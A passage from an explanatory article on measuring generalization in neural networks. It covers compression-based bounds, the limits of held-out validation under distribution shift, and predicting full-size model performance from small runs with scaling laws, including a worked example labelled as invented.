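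Such short descriptions are possible because they need not include the weights. A compression bound for the training error cannot use a code that depends on the training data. Here the code must instead be independent of the test data, so the referee can have the training set and produce the weights by following the recipe. Arora and Zhang report that their estimate is non-vacuous in many modern settings. Its weakness is that people may disagree about what an expert referee would have known and how briefly one could explain the rest.

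### What held-out data leaves open

Held-out data easily passes the random-label test because it directly measures the difference between the two networks, but it doesn't explain that difference. Gastpar and colleagues call validation a measurement made after the fact, whereas a good theory would predict how a training method behaves under new conditions and help in designing better methods.

The guarantee also covers only examples from the same source. A network that relies on watermarks may do well on held-out images with the same watermarks and badly on images without them. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) tests whether complexity measures can help here by comparing their rankings with the drop in accuracy from the CIFAR-10 training images to corrupted test images.

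Adding a test set from a second source may not settle the ranking either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether language models that do well on one unfamiliar test set also do well on another. Better models tend to do better on every test set, so the paper first removes the part of each score that performance on familiar data can predict, then checks whether the remainders on the two test sets correlate. If they do not, a model that does better than expected on one unfamiliar test set is not much more likely to do so on another.

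Validation requires a trained model, so a developer who can afford to train only one full-size model has no other candidates of that size to compare it with.

### Extrapolating from small runs

Developers of large models deal with this by training small versions of each design and predicting how the full-size versions would perform. They rely on scaling laws, which describe how test loss falls with the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power used for training. A common form is

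$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{C^{\,b}}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing and $E$, $A$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the small runs. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing.

In this invented example, each of two designs has three small runs, and the full-size run would use 100 times as much computing as the largest of them:

| Relative computing | Loss of design A | Loss of design B |
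|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.64 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 2.06 | 1.97 |

Design A is better in every small run, but its improvements shrink faster. Its loss falls by 0.50 and then by 0.25, so each tenfold increase in computing brings half the improvement of the previous one. For B, the ratio is 0.6. If both patterns continue, B will be ahead at full size, so choosing the best small model would be a mistake.

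The prediction is sensitive to small errors. If chance had raised B's third loss by 0.04, the same calculation would have predicted 2.09 at full size and favoured A. Developers can reduce this risk with more runs, but they still have to assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the measured range, with no peak like the one in double descent.

*Predictable Scaling* (2026) evaluates such predictions by comparing the predicted and actual differences in performance for a set of proposed changes. It ranks only the changes whose actual effect exceeds a noise threshold, because any order among the rest would be arbitrary. It also notes that a method may rank the changes correctly but estimate the size of their effects badly. Such a method may be good enough for choosing a design, but not for deciding whether an improvement is worth its cost.
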